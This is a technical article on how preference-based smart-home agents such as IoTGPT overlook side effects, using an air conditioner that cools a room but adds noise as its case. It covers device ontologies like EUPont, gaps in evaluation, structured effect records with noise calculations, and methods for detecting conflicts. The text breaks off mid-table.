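# Side effects in preference-based device control: how an agent should act when serving one preference harms another

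## The cooling and noise problem in a preference-based home agent

A home agent is software that operates devices such as lights, blinds, televisions and air conditioners for the people in a household. Many recent home agents use a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to turn spoken or typed requests into device commands. A preference-based agent also records what its user likes and uses that record when a request doesn't specify something. For example, "make the bedroom ready for sleep" doesn't include a temperature, so the agent picks one based on the user's earlier choices.

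A device usually changes more than one thing about a room. Suppose a user who likes a cool, quiet room asks an agent for help cooling off. If the agent turns on the air conditioner, the room becomes cooler but also louder. In *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) report this case as a limitation of IoTGPT, a home agent they designed. Their prototype can store both preferences and still act on only one, and they describe how it works in enough detail for readers to see why.

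The extra noise matters to people. *Physiological evaluations of low-level impulsive sounds generated by an air conditioner* (Soeta and Onogawa, 2023) reports that air conditioners are among the main noise sources in buildings, and that customers complain when faint, abrupt sounds from the machine disturb the silence of their living rooms and bedrooms. For good sleep, WHO's *Noise* (2011) recommends less than 30 A-weighted decibels in the bedroom at night. A-weighting adjusts the sound level for the sensitivity of human hearing. A user who likes "low noise" may want that level of quiet, or may only dislike a loud television.

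### Main effects, side effects and preferences

An environmental property is a feature of the surroundings that people have preferences about, such as temperature, noise, brightness or air quality. The main effect of a device action is the change the agent chooses it to produce, here a lower temperature. A side effect is any other change the same action causes, here more noise. Which change is the main effect depends on the purpose of the action. For someone who runs a fan at night to drown out traffic, the noise is the main effect and the moving air is a side effect.

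An agent can take an effect into account only if its description of the action includes that effect. That description often comes from an ontology, a formal, machine-readable account of kinds of things (here, devices, actions and effects) and their relations. An unmodelled side effect is one that the description leaves out.

A preference table lists the user's preferred level for each environmental property. Each context has its own table, where a context is the situation or activity in which the preferences hold, such as sleeping or exercising. A default action is what the agent does when its information is not enough to decide what to do.

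### Three failures behind one bad choice

Three faults can lead an agent to cool the room even though this makes it noisier, and fixing one does not fix the others.

The side effect may be missing from the agent's description of the action. If the ontology links the air conditioner to a lower temperature but not to noise, the agent will never weigh the user's liking for quiet against using the air conditioner, even if that liking is in the preference table. The problem is worse when the property itself, such as air movement, is missing. *Sleep quality and air conditioner use* compared wall-mounted and ceiling-mounted units in rooms at the same mean temperature, 26.4 °C. The fastest air above the bed reached 1.1 metres per second with the wall unit and 0.3 with the ceiling unit. Overall comfort and sleep efficiency did not differ significantly, but subjects felt a stronger draught from the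 wall unit, and those who slept under higher airflow woke more often. IoTGPT has no property for moving air, so a person who hates draughts cannot record that preference, whatever the ontology contains about air conditioners.

The preferences may also be too coarse to rank. If someone adds the missing noise entry, the table will read "temperature: low, noise: low". Consider a simple score in which an action gains one point for each property it moves towards the preferred level and loses one for each property it moves away from it. With only temperature on record, turning on the air conditioner scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0. With noise on record as well, turning on the air conditioner scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as doing nothing. IoTGPT doesn't compute such a score (a language model generates the settings from the table), but it lacks the same information, because two entries of "low"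 don't show which preference this user would rather give up.

The third fault is that the agent has no rule for what to do when preferences clash. Better preference data would settle many cases but not all. For instance, a user may have ranked quiet above cooling for the bedroom but said nothing about the study. The designer can have the agent cool anyway, stay quiet, run the machine at a low fan speed, or ask the user. If the designer doesn't choose one of these, the outcome depends on what the language model happens to generate.

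These faults tend to appear one at a time. While the noise entry is missing, the agent never has to compare the preferences, so nobody notices that they are too coarse.

### How IoTGPT turns a request into commands

Yu and colleagues built IoTGPT on Samsung SmartThings, a commercial platform that lets software control household devices. A phone app sends the user's request to a server, where a language model (GPT-4o by default) processes it in three stages called Decompose, Derive and Refine.

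In the Decompose stage, the model first sorts the request into one of three types: a command to carry out now, a question about a device's state, or a trigger-action rule ("if this happens, do that"). IoTGPT then fetches a list of the home's devices and their functions, and the model breaks the request into subtasks and names a device for each. For example, "Make the bedroom ready for sleep" might be split into adjusting the air conditioner's temperature, setting the humidifier level and dimming the sleep light. The device list is meant to stop the model from proposing steps the home cannot perform, such as lowering smart blinds in a home that has none.

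The Derive stage turns each subtask into commands that the SmartThings interface accepts. The platform's documentation is 9.3 megabytes, so IoTGPT retrieves only the parts relevant to each subtask for the model. The model leaves a placeholder for any value the user has not specified. For the air-conditioner subtask, the commands turn the unit on, then set its mode and then its temperature, with placeholders for both values.

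The model applies the user's preferences at the Refine stage. It receives the request, the subtasks and the preference table for the relevant context, and fills in the placeholders, for example with 20 °C. It can also add subtasks. If the user has a strong preference for security, the model may add "lock the windows" to a bedtime routine. Yu and colleagues don't describe the model using the table to drop a subtask or swap one device for another.

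In the cooling case, the model picks the air conditioner in the Decompose stage, from general knowledge and the device list, before the preference table is used. Even with noise in the ontology, the Refine stage as described could lower the fan speed or choose a milder temperature, but replacing the air conditioner with an open window would take more than a new ontology entry.

IoTGPT first runs the commands on simulated devices in a virtual copy of the home and inspects the logs. When a command violates the platform's specification or fails at run time, the model receives the error message and revises the faulty part, for up to about three to five rounds. This check catches a command that sets a nonexistent air-conditioner mode, but not a valid command that makes the bedroom noisy.

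The user then reviews the proposed commands once, at the end. The model briefly explains them, and the user can reply in ordinary language to remove a step, add one or change a value. Yu and colleagues limit the user's involvement to this review so that people don't have to supervise every stage. IoTGPT also flags choices as uncertain when it lacks evidence of the user's preferences. In the cooling case, the agent has good evidence that the user likes a low temperature, and nothing in the description of the flag suggests that it would appear, so the user has to remember that the machine is loud.

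After the review, IoTGPT carries out immediate commands and installs trigger-action rules to wait for their conditions.

### Task memory

IoTGPT stores the results of this work for reuse in its task memory, a graph with three levels. The top level holds tasks, one for each request the user has made. The middle level holds subtasks with their command sequences. Several tasks can share a subtask. For example, "adjust air conditioner temperature" can be part of both a request about sleep and one about a hot kitchen. The bottom level holds contexts, each with a keyword such as "sleeping" and the values IoTGPT chose for it, such as cooling mode at 20 °C.

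IoTGPT compares each new request with the stored tasks, using numerical representations that place sentences of similar meaning close together. If it finds a match, it can skip the Decompose stage, the Derive stage or both. If the context keyword also matches, it combines the stored commands with the stored values and skips the personalisation step.

Reuse makes the agent faster and more consistent, and it preserves both mistakes and corrections. If a user objects to the air conditioner at the final review, the stored subtask or values change, and the correction carries over to later requests. If the user accepts the proposal, the agent can issue the same cooling command for the next similar request without checking the preference table again. This follows from the design Yu and colleagues describe, but they did not measure it.

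### How device logs become preferences

Most systems that learn from behaviour learn how a person uses particular devices, for example that they set the air conditioner to 22 °C. This is of little use when the air conditioner breaks and only a fan is left. Yu and colleagues therefore translate device histories into preferences about six properties of the environment: air quality, brightness, humidity, noise, temperature and security. These properties come from EUPont, an existing ontology for household automation, which also records which properties a command affects and in which direction.

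The language model uses the log of past device commands, the context of each command, and these command-to-property links to infer a level, such as low, medium or high, for each property in each context. Yu and colleagues give the model a few worked examples and let it judge the levels. They rejected fixed rules for converting device settings into levels because the settings come in incompatible units (degrees, percentages, lux) and because a preference for security has no single setting and shows up in habits, such as how often someone locks the windows. The extraction runs periodically, for example daily, or when a table is out of date.

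Because the tables refer to properties, IoTGPT can learn from the air conditioner that a user likes cool rooms, then use that preference to set the speed of a fan it has never operated. This transfer between devices is the scheme's main attraction. It also makes the ontology very influential, since the links between commands and properties determine both what the agent learns and what it does.

A missing noise entry can therefore distort the learning too. A user might switch off the air conditioner every night at eleven because it rattles. The log would show an air-conditioner command, which the ontology links to temperature, so the model would probably infer, wrongly, that the user likes a warmer room at night. Yu and colleagues report no such case, but nothing in the extraction procedure they describe would prevent it.

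IoTGPT may also use the wrong preference table. It extracts a context keyword from the request and looks for a table with the same keyword. If it finds none, it uses the "normal" table, which holds the user's overall preferences regardless of context. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that IoTGPT infers context only from the user's words, not from cameras or sensors. A person lying in bed who says "help me cool off" has not mentioned sleep, so the agent may well use the normal table and miss a strong preference for quiet stored under "sleeping". Over time, the user's corrections create new log entries, from which IoTGPT can build more specific tables.

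### The stated limitation

Near the end of their paper, Yu and colleagues discuss a user who likes both low temperature and low noise. They write that it is unclear which preference the system should put first. Their prototype relies on EUPont and does not account for side effects, so "it defaults to turning on the air conditioner". They concede that this serves the user badly if they care more about quiet than cooling.

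A default action, strictly speaking, is a choice for cases that the agent's information leaves open, so the word "defaults" fits IoTGPT's behavior only loosely. Its data leaves nothing open here, because the user likes a low temperature, the air conditioner lowers the temperature, and no entry counts against using the air conditioner. Nobody at the design stage weighed cooling against quiet and chose cooling. The apparent policy of putting temperature first comes from a gap in the ontology. If the ontology had recorded the air conditioner's noise and omitted its cooling, the same agent would have had a reason to keep it off.

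For future work, Yu and colleagues propose to extend the ontology to represent side effects and to store preferences in finer detail. Neither proposal includes a rule for resolving the clashes between preferences that would remain.

### The evaluation

The main test measured whether IoTGPT produces the right commands. Yu and colleagues assembled 97 tasks, each pairing a request with the device commands that human annotators had labelled as correct. The tasks included 55 immediate commands, 32 trigger-action rules and 10 questions about devices. They ran IoTGPT and two earlier language-model agents, Sasha and SAGE, on these tasks in a virtual home with 26 simulated devices. Sasha's code was unavailable, so they rebuilt it from its published description.

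They used four measures:

- The successful task rate is the share of tasks in which the agent generated and executed every required command. It ignores whether the values suit the user.
- The excessive control rate is the share of tasks with commands beyond the required ones.
- The insufficient control rate is the share with a required command missing.
- The syntax error rate is the share with at least one command that breaks the platform's specification.

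IoTGPT did the tasks twice, first with an empty memory and then with a full one, on reworded versions of the same requests. Yu and colleagues switched off all user feedback, repeated the runs three times and used four language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5.

With an empty memory, IoTGPT successfully completed up to 83.51% of tasks (81 of 97), while Sasha with GPT-4o completed 49.48% (48 tasks). A full memory raised IoTGPT's success rate by up to 18.31%. With GPT-4o, the full memory also cut the average time per request by 34.44% and the average cost by 25.33%. SAGE plans every request from scratch, and some of its requests took up to 151 seconds.

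With an empty memory, the excessive control rate ranged from 8.25% to 21.65% depending on the model, but Yu and colleagues found that many of the extra commands were potentially useful. Asked to save energy when nobody is at home, IoTGPT turned off the appliances and also locked the door, which the annotators had not required. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash added more such steps than GPT-4o did, and their success rates fell because commands outside the fixed list of correct ones counted as errors, even when they were useful.

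To test personalisation, Yu and colleagues asked fifteen participants aged 24 to 32 to rate the three agents on eight of the tasks, in two homes of nine devices each. The first home had an air conditioner, a thermostat and a smart lock; the second had a fan, a smart window and a camera instead. Participants could not build up a real history within a session, so the researchers had GPT-4o generate 100 random device logs and extracted the preference tables from those. Participants studied the tables, then rated from 1 to 7 how well each agent had served the preferences in them.

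IoTGPT scored much higher than SAGE and Sasha. In the first home, its choice of devices scored 6.28 on average, against 3.52 for SAGE and 2.44 for Sasha, and its settings scored 6.02, against 3.04 and 2.20. In the second home, where it had to carry preferences over to other devices, its scores fell to 5.63 for device choice and 5.57 for settings, still far above the other agents' scores. The differences between all pairs of agents were statistically significant. These are good results for transferring preferences between devices, but the participants were rating the agents on behalf of an invented person. Someone who is told that a fictional user likes quiet has less reason to think about compressor noise than someone who has to sleep beside the compressor.

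The same fifteen people also tried IoTGPT, SAGE and the ordinary SmartThings app on three automation scenarios of increasing difficulty. IoTGPT with a full memory was the fastest and received the best usability scores. One participant in the studies complained that the television volume had suddenly jumped to 100. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues propose a built-in cap, perhaps at 50. Such a cap would limit the main effect of a volume command, but it wouldn't reduce noise from a device whose commands never mention sound.

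### Why the tests could not expose the problem

None of these experiments could have shown that IoTGPT sacrifices quiet for cooling. Yu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, which is inferred from their tables and the definitions of their measures.

The first piece of evidence is their list of which devices bear on which property in the personalisation study:

| Property | First home | Second home |
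|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Air conditioner, thermostat, temperature and humidity sensor | Fan, temperature and humidity sensor |
| Humidity | Air conditioner | Fan |
| Brightness | Light, blind | Light, blind |
| Noise | Television, vacuum cleaner | Television, vacuum cleaner |
| Air quality | Air conditioner, air-quality sensor | Smart window, air-quality sensor |
| Security | Door lock | Home camera |

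The format can list a device under several properties, as it does for the air conditioner, which appears under temperature, humidity and air quality but not under noise. The fan and the smart window are also missing from noise, though on most streets an open window lets in sound along with fresh air. Moving a preference from the air conditioner to the fan therefore doesn't fix the omission.

The tasks have a similar gap. Yu and colleagues label each of the eight tasks with the properties it involves, and they label "Help me cool off" with temperature alone. An agent that ran the air conditioner at full power would have met the task's only condition. Five of the other tasks, including requests for a good study environment and for the best sleeping environment, are labeled with both temperature and noise. In these tasks, the two preferences could have conflicted for any user who likes a room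 cool and quiet. But only the television and the vacuum cleaner are listed under noise, so an agent that started the air conditioner and switched off the television would appear to have satisfied both.

The four measures in the main test count commands without measuring their effects on the room. They may even penalize an agent for avoiding side effects. If the annotators' answer for a request is to turn on the air conditioner, an agent that instead opens a window to keep the room quiet has omitted a required command and added an unrequired one, so it would score worse on three of the four measures.

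Some of this problem came with the borrowed tasks, 35 of which originated with Sasha and 47 with SAGE. For *Sasha*, King, Yu and colleagues (2023) wrote 40 requests modelled on popular automations from IFTTT, a service where people share trigger-action rules. One request is "Help me cool off", listed with the example "Turn A/C on". Their measures record whether the agent picked devices of a type relevant to the goal, so the air conditioner fully meets their standard for a request for cooling.

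King and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate plans and explain their ratings, and sorted the complaints into seven kinds of failure. Five concern the choice or setting of devices and two concern sensors. None concerns side effects, which is unsurprising because the raters saw only a floor plan and a written description of what the home had done. When the agent responded to "give me some privacy" by turning off all the lights and audio devices, one rater wanted the lights to stay on. That complaint can be read as an objection to a side effect, being left in the dark, but King and colleagues filed it under extra devices, alongside plans that switch on both the television and the speaker.

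The tasks in *SAGE* (2023) were even less likely to raise the issue, because the home they used had two televisions, a refrigerator, a dishwasher and four lights, but nothing to cool a room. Each test was scored as a pass or a fail, in most cases by whether the devices finished in the right state. A device state can record that an air conditioner is on and set to 20 °C, but its loudness in the bedroom would have to be measured by a microphone or reported by the person trying to sleep.

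## Writing side effects into a device ontology

The most direct way to stop an agent from overlooking a side effect is to write the effect into its description of the action. Yu and colleagues propose this for IoTGPT, the home agent that cools a room for a user who also wants quiet. How much work this takes depends on what the existing ontology already contains and how much detail each entry needs.

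### The case for describing effects in advance

If a device ontology lists the effects of each action, an agent can check every action against every preference before it changes anything in the room. This takes little computation, since 30 possible actions and six environmental properties make only 180 pairs. The agent looks up all of them, including pairs that neither the user nor the designer considered.

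The same entries let the agent explain its choice. For example, it can tell the user that it left the air conditioner off because the machine raises noise in the bedroom and the user's table for sleeping lists low noise. If one of those statements is wrong, the user can see which entry to correct.

An agent can also use written effects from the first night, whereas an agent that learns from its own home's data has to make the room noisy at least once to find out that the machine is loud. Because an ontology arranges things in classes, one line about cooling systems covers every air conditioner in every home that uses the ontology, including models released later.

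All of this holds only for effects that someone has actually written down, so it matters what real ontologies contain.

### The purpose of EUPont

IoTGPT takes its effects from EUPont. Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello present EUPont in *A High-Level Semantic Approach to End-User Development in the Internet of Things* (2019) as a tool for people who write their own trigger-action rules. On services such as IFTTT, those rules are tied to brands. *A Semantic Web Approach to Simplifying Trigger-Action Programming in the IoT* (2017), by the same researchers, gives the example of Susan, whose kitchen, living room and office each have a different brand of smart lamp. She needs three rules to have the lights come on when she walks in, but with EUPont she needs only one: "If I enter a closed space, then turn its lights on".

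To build the ontology, Corno and colleagues took the 379 devices and services on IFTTT in March 2017 and grouped their triggers and actions by behaviour. "Set the temperature", for example, covers actions from 20 different devices. The groups form a hierarchy, so "illuminate the place" includes both "turn the lights on" and "open the blinds". Built-in inference rules then connect the groups to real devices. Any device that offers a heating service and accepts a command to set a value is classed as able to "set the temperature", so a rule that sets the temperature will also work with a thermostat bought later.

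EUPont doesn't determine which device to use when several would work. Corno and colleagues note that a system could choose based on the user's preferences or by machine learning. Side effects matter most in this choice, since lamps and open blinds both brighten a room but only open blinds let the neighbours see in.

In the 2019 study, thirty students, half with programming experience, wrote rules for five scenarios twice, once with EUPont's general terms and once with brand-specific terms modeled on IFTTT's. With EUPont they made fewer mistakes (0.12 wrong triggers and 0.04 wrong actions per rule, against 0.28 and 0.20) and needed about 25 seconds per rule instead of 40. Some found the general terms too vague and wanted, for example, to light a room with the lamps but not the shades. The study is good evidence that people understand EUPont's categories, but because the students only composed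 rules on a screen, it doesn't show whether EUPont's list of effects is complete.

The list is probably incomplete because Corno and colleagues grouped actions by what people use them for, which is the main effect. An air conditioner also makes a bedroom louder, but hardly anyone would write a rule to start one for that reason.

### EUPont 2.0, class by class

Monge Roffarello's *EUPont* documents version 2.0 of the ontology, which divides actions on the environment into those that decrease a condition and those that increase one. Both groups have classes for air quality, humidity, lighting, security and temperature, but only the decreasing group has one for noise. The two groups share a general class for comfort settings.

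An action's parent classes show which effects EUPont gives it:

| Action | Parent classes |
|---|---|
| Enable cooling system | Decrease temperature |
| Disable cooling system | Increase temperature |
| Open window | Decrease temperature, increase lighting |
| Turn alarm off | Decrease noise, decrease security |
| Set temperature | Decrease temperature, increase temperature |
| Increase volume | Increase user connectivity |
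| Start vacuum | Start cleaning |
| Start listening to music | Start entertainment |

In EUPont, turning off an alarm is the only action under "decrease noise", so an agent looking for ways to make a room quieter would not find "disable cooling system" or even "decrease volume". EUPont groups the volume actions with enabling notifications and muting calls, presumably because they affect how easily a caller can reach the user.

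The format does allow side effects, however, so the missing ones are a gap in the ontology's content. An open window has two parents, lower temperature and more light. The alarm entry is a complete example of a main effect with a side effect, because someone who silences the alarm for quiet also loses protection. An editor could record the noise of a cooling system by adding one class, "increase noise", as a second parent of "enable cooling system".

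Rising noise does appear among EUPont's triggers, the events that can start a rule. The trigger for someone starting to listen to music has "increased noise level" as a parent, but the only parent of the corresponding action, "start listening to music", is entertainment. EUPont also has a relation that links an action to an event it sets off. An editor could use this relation to link "enable cooling system" to a rise in noise, but no action class in the documentation uses it.

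Hand-written ontologies also contain mistakes. One event in EUPont has the internal identifier "security system enabled" but the label "started listening music", so someone reading the entry by its label would think that listening to music makes a home more secure. Software that uses the identifiers would be unaffected, but a language model given the labels could be misled.

For IoTGPT, Yu and colleagues cite *A High-Level Approach Towards End User Development in the IoT* (2017), which sorts triggers and actions into nine categories, including temperature, lighting, humidity and news, but not noise, air quality or security. IoTGPT's six properties match version 2.0 much better. LovPortal's *EUPont* (2018), a catalogue entry, gives February 2018 as its creation date and February 2025 as the latest submission. But version 2.0 lacks some links in Yu and colleagues' device list, such as the one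 between the television and noise, so they may have worked from another version or added links of their own.

### What a parent class leaves out

If the cooling action had a parent class for noise, the agent could detect that the two preferences conflict. It would learn little else, because a parent class specifies only which property changes and in which direction.

It gives no size, so a quiet bedroom unit and a loud old one would have identical entries. Numbers are not hard to add to an ontology. In *Use-case-driven ontology modeling with the NeOn methodology for ambient assisted living* (2026), for example, an oven program includes the temperature the oven must keep, 250 °C in one case. But that temperature is a setting for the oven's main effect, and the missing numbers are mostly about side effects.

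EUPont also omits the conditions under which an effect occurs. It links opening a window to a lower temperature, which is right only when it is cooler outside. On a 36 °C afternoon, an agent that relied on this entry would heat the room. The format also doesn't distinguish effects that happen together from effects that are alternatives. Opening a window has two parents because both effects happen together, but "set temperature" has both "decrease temperature" and "increase temperature" as parents because the direction depends on how warm the room already is. The agent has to know from elsewhere whether two parents mean "and" or "or".

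EUPont lets a rule specify where an action happens, but the effects may occur somewhere else. For example, an air conditioner with an outdoor unit cools a room but makes noise both there and outdoors. Duration also matters, because the noise stops when the machine does, while the room stays cool for a while. An agent with that information could cool the bedroom before bedtime and then switch the machine off, which might satisfy preferences for both coolness and quiet.

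The last missing item is a field for how certain a side effect is. A running compressor always makes some noise, but the noise from an open window depends on the traffic. EUPont uses OWL, a standard ontology language in which a missing statement means "unknown", so an agent that treats a missing noise entry as "no noise" is making an unsupported assumption. A certainty field would also let an editor distinguish a device that someone measured and found silent from one that nobody has checked.

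### An effect record, worked through

One way to hold this information is to make every effect a separate record attached to an action. Suppose it is eleven at night, the bedroom is at 28 °C, the air outside is at 24 °C, and the background noise at the bed is 25 decibels (A-weighted, like all the levels below). The records might look like this, with invented but plausible figures:

| Action | Property | Change | Condition | Place | Duration | Certainty |
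|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner on, full power | Felt temperature | 4 °C lower | Window closed | Bedroom | Builds over an hour, outlasts the machine | High |
| Air conditioner on, full power | Noise | 50 dB at the bed | None | Bedroom | While on | Medium |
| Air conditioner on, full power | Noise | Higher, size unknown | None | Outside wall | While on | High |
| Fan on, low speed | Felt temperature | 2 °C lower | Air cooler than skin | Bedroom | While on | Medium |
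| Fan on, low speed | Noise | 27 dB at the bed | None | Bedroom | While on | Medium |
| Fan on, low speed | Air movement | Faster | None | Bedroom | While on | High |
| Window open | Felt temperature | Up to 3 °C lower | Cooler outside | Bedroom | Slow, outlasts closing | Medium |
| Window open | Noise | 42 dB at the bed | Traffic in the street | Bedroom | While open | Low |

The records use felt temperature because a fan cools people by moving air over their skin and leaves the air itself about as warm as before.

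The agent first sets aside any record whose condition doesn't hold. It can then look for conflicts with a short query, written here in SPARQL, the standard query language for this kind of data:

```
SELECT ?action ?helped ?harmed WHERE {
  ?action :hasEffect ?e1, ?e2 .
  ?e1 :property ?helped ; :direction ?d1 ; :place :bedroom .
  ?e2 :property ?harmed ; :direction ?d2 ; :place :bedroom .
  ?p1 :property ?helped ; :wanted ?d1 .
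  ?p2 :property ?harmed ; :wanted ?w .
  FILTER (?d2 != ?w)
}
```

The query returns any action with two effects in the bedroom, one in the direction the user wants (`?e1`) and one in the opposite direction (`?e2`). The entries `?p1` and `?p2` come from the preference table. For a user who wants a low felt temperature and low noise, the query returns all three actions, each with felt temperature as the property helped and noise as the property harmed. With only the effects in EUPont 2.0, it would return no conflict between cooling and quiet.

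Every option conflicts because everything that cools this room also makes some noise or lets some in. To tell the options apart, the agent needs the sizes. Noise levels don't add up the way degrees do. Two sources with levels L₁ and L₂ combine to

L = 10 · log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10)).

In a bedroom at 25 decibels, the fan brings the total to 29.1, the open window to 42.1 and the air conditioner to 50.0. Only the fan stays under the 30 decibels that WHO recommends for sleep. If the same air conditioner produced 50 decibels in a living room where the television was already at 55, the total would rise to only 56.2. The record should store the level a device produces by itself, because an entry such as "25 decibels louder", which is right for the bedroom, would be badly wrong for the living room.

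The fan may not be the best choice, because it cools less than the air conditioner and its draught would bother some people. IoTGPT's preference tables have no entry for draughts.

### Noise figures from product labels

Official product data can supply some of these sizes for noise. The EU energy label for air conditioners, introduced by a 2011 regulation, gives separate sound levels for the indoor and outdoor units. The EU's public product register, EPREL, holds label data by model, so software that can identify the model could look the figures up. EU rules also require manufacturers of household fans to publish a sound level. The US EnergyGuide label for room air conditioners has no noise figure, and no label could give one for an open window, since that noise comes from the street.

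The EU figure is a sound power level, which describes how much sound the machine gives off in total. The sleeper hears the sound pressure level at the bed, which also depends on the distance and on how much sound the room absorbs. A common approximation is

Lₚ = L_w + 10 · log₁₀(Q / 4πr² + 4 / R),

where L_w is the level on the label, r is the distance in metres, Q describes how nearby surfaces direct the sound (2 for a unit on a wall), and R measures the room's absorption in square metres. For a unit with 55 decibels on its label, two metres from the bed in a furnished bedroom with R = 15, the formula gives about 50 decibels, the figure in the records above.

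The label figure also comes from one standard test condition, while a person going to bed would want the figure for the lowest fan speed. A single level misses the faint, abrupt sounds that customers complain about, according to Soeta and Onogawa. So label data could fill the gap that caused IoTGPT's mistake, by showing that an air conditioner is a noise source and roughly how loud it is at full power. Someone would have to measure the noise at a particular bed to find out whether the quiet mode stays below 30 decibels there.

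An ontology can combine both levels of detail. The class of cooling systems would carry a general record, "raises noise in its room by an unknown amount", and the entry for a particular model would replace the unknown amount with a figure when one exists.

### Whether other frameworks can state a side effect

DogOnt, another of the several ontologies for homes and devices, does not obviously supply what EUPont lacks. As Corno and colleagues describe it, DogOnt covers where a device is, what it can do and the technical details needed to control it. These categories describe the device itself, so they can express that an air conditioner is in the bedroom and switched on, but they have no obvious place for its effect on the room.

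SAREF is a shared vocabulary for smart appliances that the Dutch research organisation TNO developed for the European Commission. It connects a device to the properties that the device controls or measures. The word "controls" describes an air conditioner's effect on temperature well but its effect on noise poorly, because the machine causes noise without regulating it.

SSN began as an ontology for sensors and their observations. Its newer core, SOSA, also covers actuations, in which a device changes a property of something. A designer could record a change in noise as an actuation, and SSN's terms for what a device can do under given conditions could help with the condition field. However, an actuation describes a particular event, while a planning agent needs to know what would happen if it gave a command. Corno and colleagues also report a complaint that SSN's detail can make it slow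 to query. That would matter less in one home, with perhaps a few hundred effect records, than in a large sensor network.

The Domotic Effects framework ("domotic" means "to do with home automation") comes closer, although it uses the word "effect" differently. For Corno and Razzak (2015), in *Real-Time Monitoring of High-Level States in Smart Environments*, an effect is a user's goal whose value software computes from the states of devices. A simple effect depends on one device. For instance, a lamp that is on provides illumination, and so does an open shutter. A complex effect combines others with logical operators, so a house might count as secure when all its outside doors and windows are closed. A designer could define quiet in the same way:

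quiet bedroom = NOT (air conditioner on) AND NOT (television on) AND (window closed).

Corno and Razzak compute such values for the current state of the home, but an agent could also compute them for a state it is considering, and find that turning on the air conditioner would make "quiet bedroom" false. This approach records the side effect with the goal instead of the device. The result is easy to read, but whenever the household buys a device, someone has to revise every goal it might spoil, whereas an effect record comes with the device. The paper also uses only true and false values, so a quiet fan added to the definition would make the goal false just as a loud air conditioner does, although the framework allows operators on real numbers.

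Other work shows that people may leave out side effects even when a format has room for several effects. *A Survey on Semantic Modeling for Building Energy Management* (2024) describes BOnSAI, an ontology that models what a device's operations need and produce, along with the environmental conditions the device monitors or controls. *A Realistic Dataset for the Smart Home Device Scheduling Problem for DCOPs* (2017) gives each device a location and maps each action to a set of properties of the home. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) also gives each device a set of environmental effects, and it considers sound among other properties. Yet it lists only temperature for its example fan, and only temperature and humidity for its example window. These are just illustrations, but both omit sound, as EUPont does.

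### The ramification problem

Even carefully completed records list only direct effects. Suppose an air conditioner dries the air, a trigger-action rule starts the humidifier when the air is dry, and the humidifier hums. The hum is an indirect effect of turning on the air conditioner, but the air conditioner's manufacturer wouldn't list it, because it depends on the household's other devices and rules. Researchers who study formal reasoning about actions call the difficulty of representing indirect effects the ramification problem. This problem is a weakness of the whole approach, because a list compiled device by device can't cover every home.

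The usual approach is to write general laws and let software work out the consequences. One law might be that a running humidifier makes noise in its room, and another that dry air starts this household's humidifier. The agent can then infer that running the air conditioner will lead to humidifier noise, even if nobody wrote that combination down. This is feasible in a home. Corno and Razzak recompute all their defined effects whenever a device changes state, and they report response times of a few milliseconds.

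The laws in a device ontology have to specify what causes what. Suppose an ontology contains only the constraint that the nursery is noisy if the air conditioner is running and the bedroom door is open. The air conditioner is running, the door is closed and the nursery is quiet. If the agent opens the door, the nursery will become noisy, but the constraint is also consistent with the air conditioner stopping instead. A causal law, under which the running air conditioner and the open door together produce the noise, rules out that second outcome.

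A designer can also limit the search to chains that end in a property someone has a preference about. The preference tables in IoTGPT list six such properties. With this limit, the agent will miss side effects on any property that isn't in the tables, such as air movement.

The conditions on an effect are harder to list completely than a chain of effects. An open window cools a room if it is cooler outside, unless the heating comes on in response, the shutter behind it is closed, or the room faces a hot courtyard. Each exception can have its own exceptions, so an editor has to choose where to stop.

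These difficulties are a weak reason to leave well-known effects out of the ontology. IoTGPT's mistake involved no chain of effects and no unusual condition, and one general entry would have recorded the missing noise effect. The ramification problem is more serious for effects peculiar to one home, such as a bookshelf that rattles when the compressor starts. A general ontology will not list that rattle, so the agent can learn about it only from a sensor or from someone in the household.

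## Detecting side effects from rules, declarations and sensor data

General descriptions of devices miss effects peculiar to one home, such as the rattling bookshelf. In *Policy Conflicts in Home Automation*, Maternaghan and Turner (2013) consider it unrealistic to expect precise models of all domestic appliances, because the designs are typically proprietary and too varied. An agent can instead look for effects and conflicts in the actual home, using its installed rules, the declarations supplied with its software, and its sensor readings.

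Finding an effect and finding a conflict are separate tasks. A microphone can show that the bedroom gets louder when the air conditioner starts, but not whether anyone minds. Most detection methods focus on conflicts and take the effects from a list someone wrote.

### Locking the properties of a room

One simple way to catch clashes is to make each device reserve the properties it is about to change. Wilson (2005), in *An Online Environmental Approach to Service Interaction Management in Home Automation*, set out an online approach, meaning one that checks for clashes while the devices are running. Maternaghan and Turner describe how the method works in the form that Wilson developed with Kolberg and Magill. The designer defines each device's effects on "environment variables", such as temperature, and the system can lock a variable in one of three ways:

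- Only one device may change the variable.
- Several devices may change it, but only in the same direction.
- Any device may raise or lower it.

Suppose a running heater has locked the temperature so that other devices may only raise it. A second heater can start, but a request from an air conditioner to lower the temperature causes a conflict. The idea of locking comes from operating systems, which use locks to stop two programs from overwriting each other's data.

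The method originally covered only an appliance's main function. *Considering Side Effects in Service Interactions in Home Automation* (Wilson, Kolberg and Magill, 2008) extended it to side effects. In the paper's example, an air conditioner cools the air but also lowers the humidity. Once the designer has listed that second effect, the system can detect that the air conditioner is working against a humidifier. It could treat noise the same way if someone lists it as an effect.

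Maternaghan and Turner object that whether two effects conflict can be subjective. In some regions, people like an open fire for its looks and run the air conditioning to keep the room from overheating. A strict lock on temperature would report a conflict in a room that is exactly as its owners want it. The same problem arises with noise when someone runs a fan for its hum.

Maternaghan and Turner's home automation system, Homer, leaves more of this to the user. When someone writes a new rule, Homer checks whether it could be active at the same time as an existing one, then whether the two rules' actions conflict. The second check relies on users to describe how each action affects the environment. Homer makes these checks when the user writes the rule because residents may be out when a clash occurs and probably wouldn't want the interruption anyway. This deals with the open fire, but a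 user who forgets that the air conditioner is loud will get no warning about the noise.

### Declared effects in DepSys

Software developers could supply the effects instead of users. Munir and Stankovic (2014), in *DepSys*, propose a platform on which a household installs apps that share the home's devices, much as phone apps share a camera. For every device that an app wants to control, its developer declares three things in a file:

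| Declaration | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Which property the app changes, and how | Humidity: increase |
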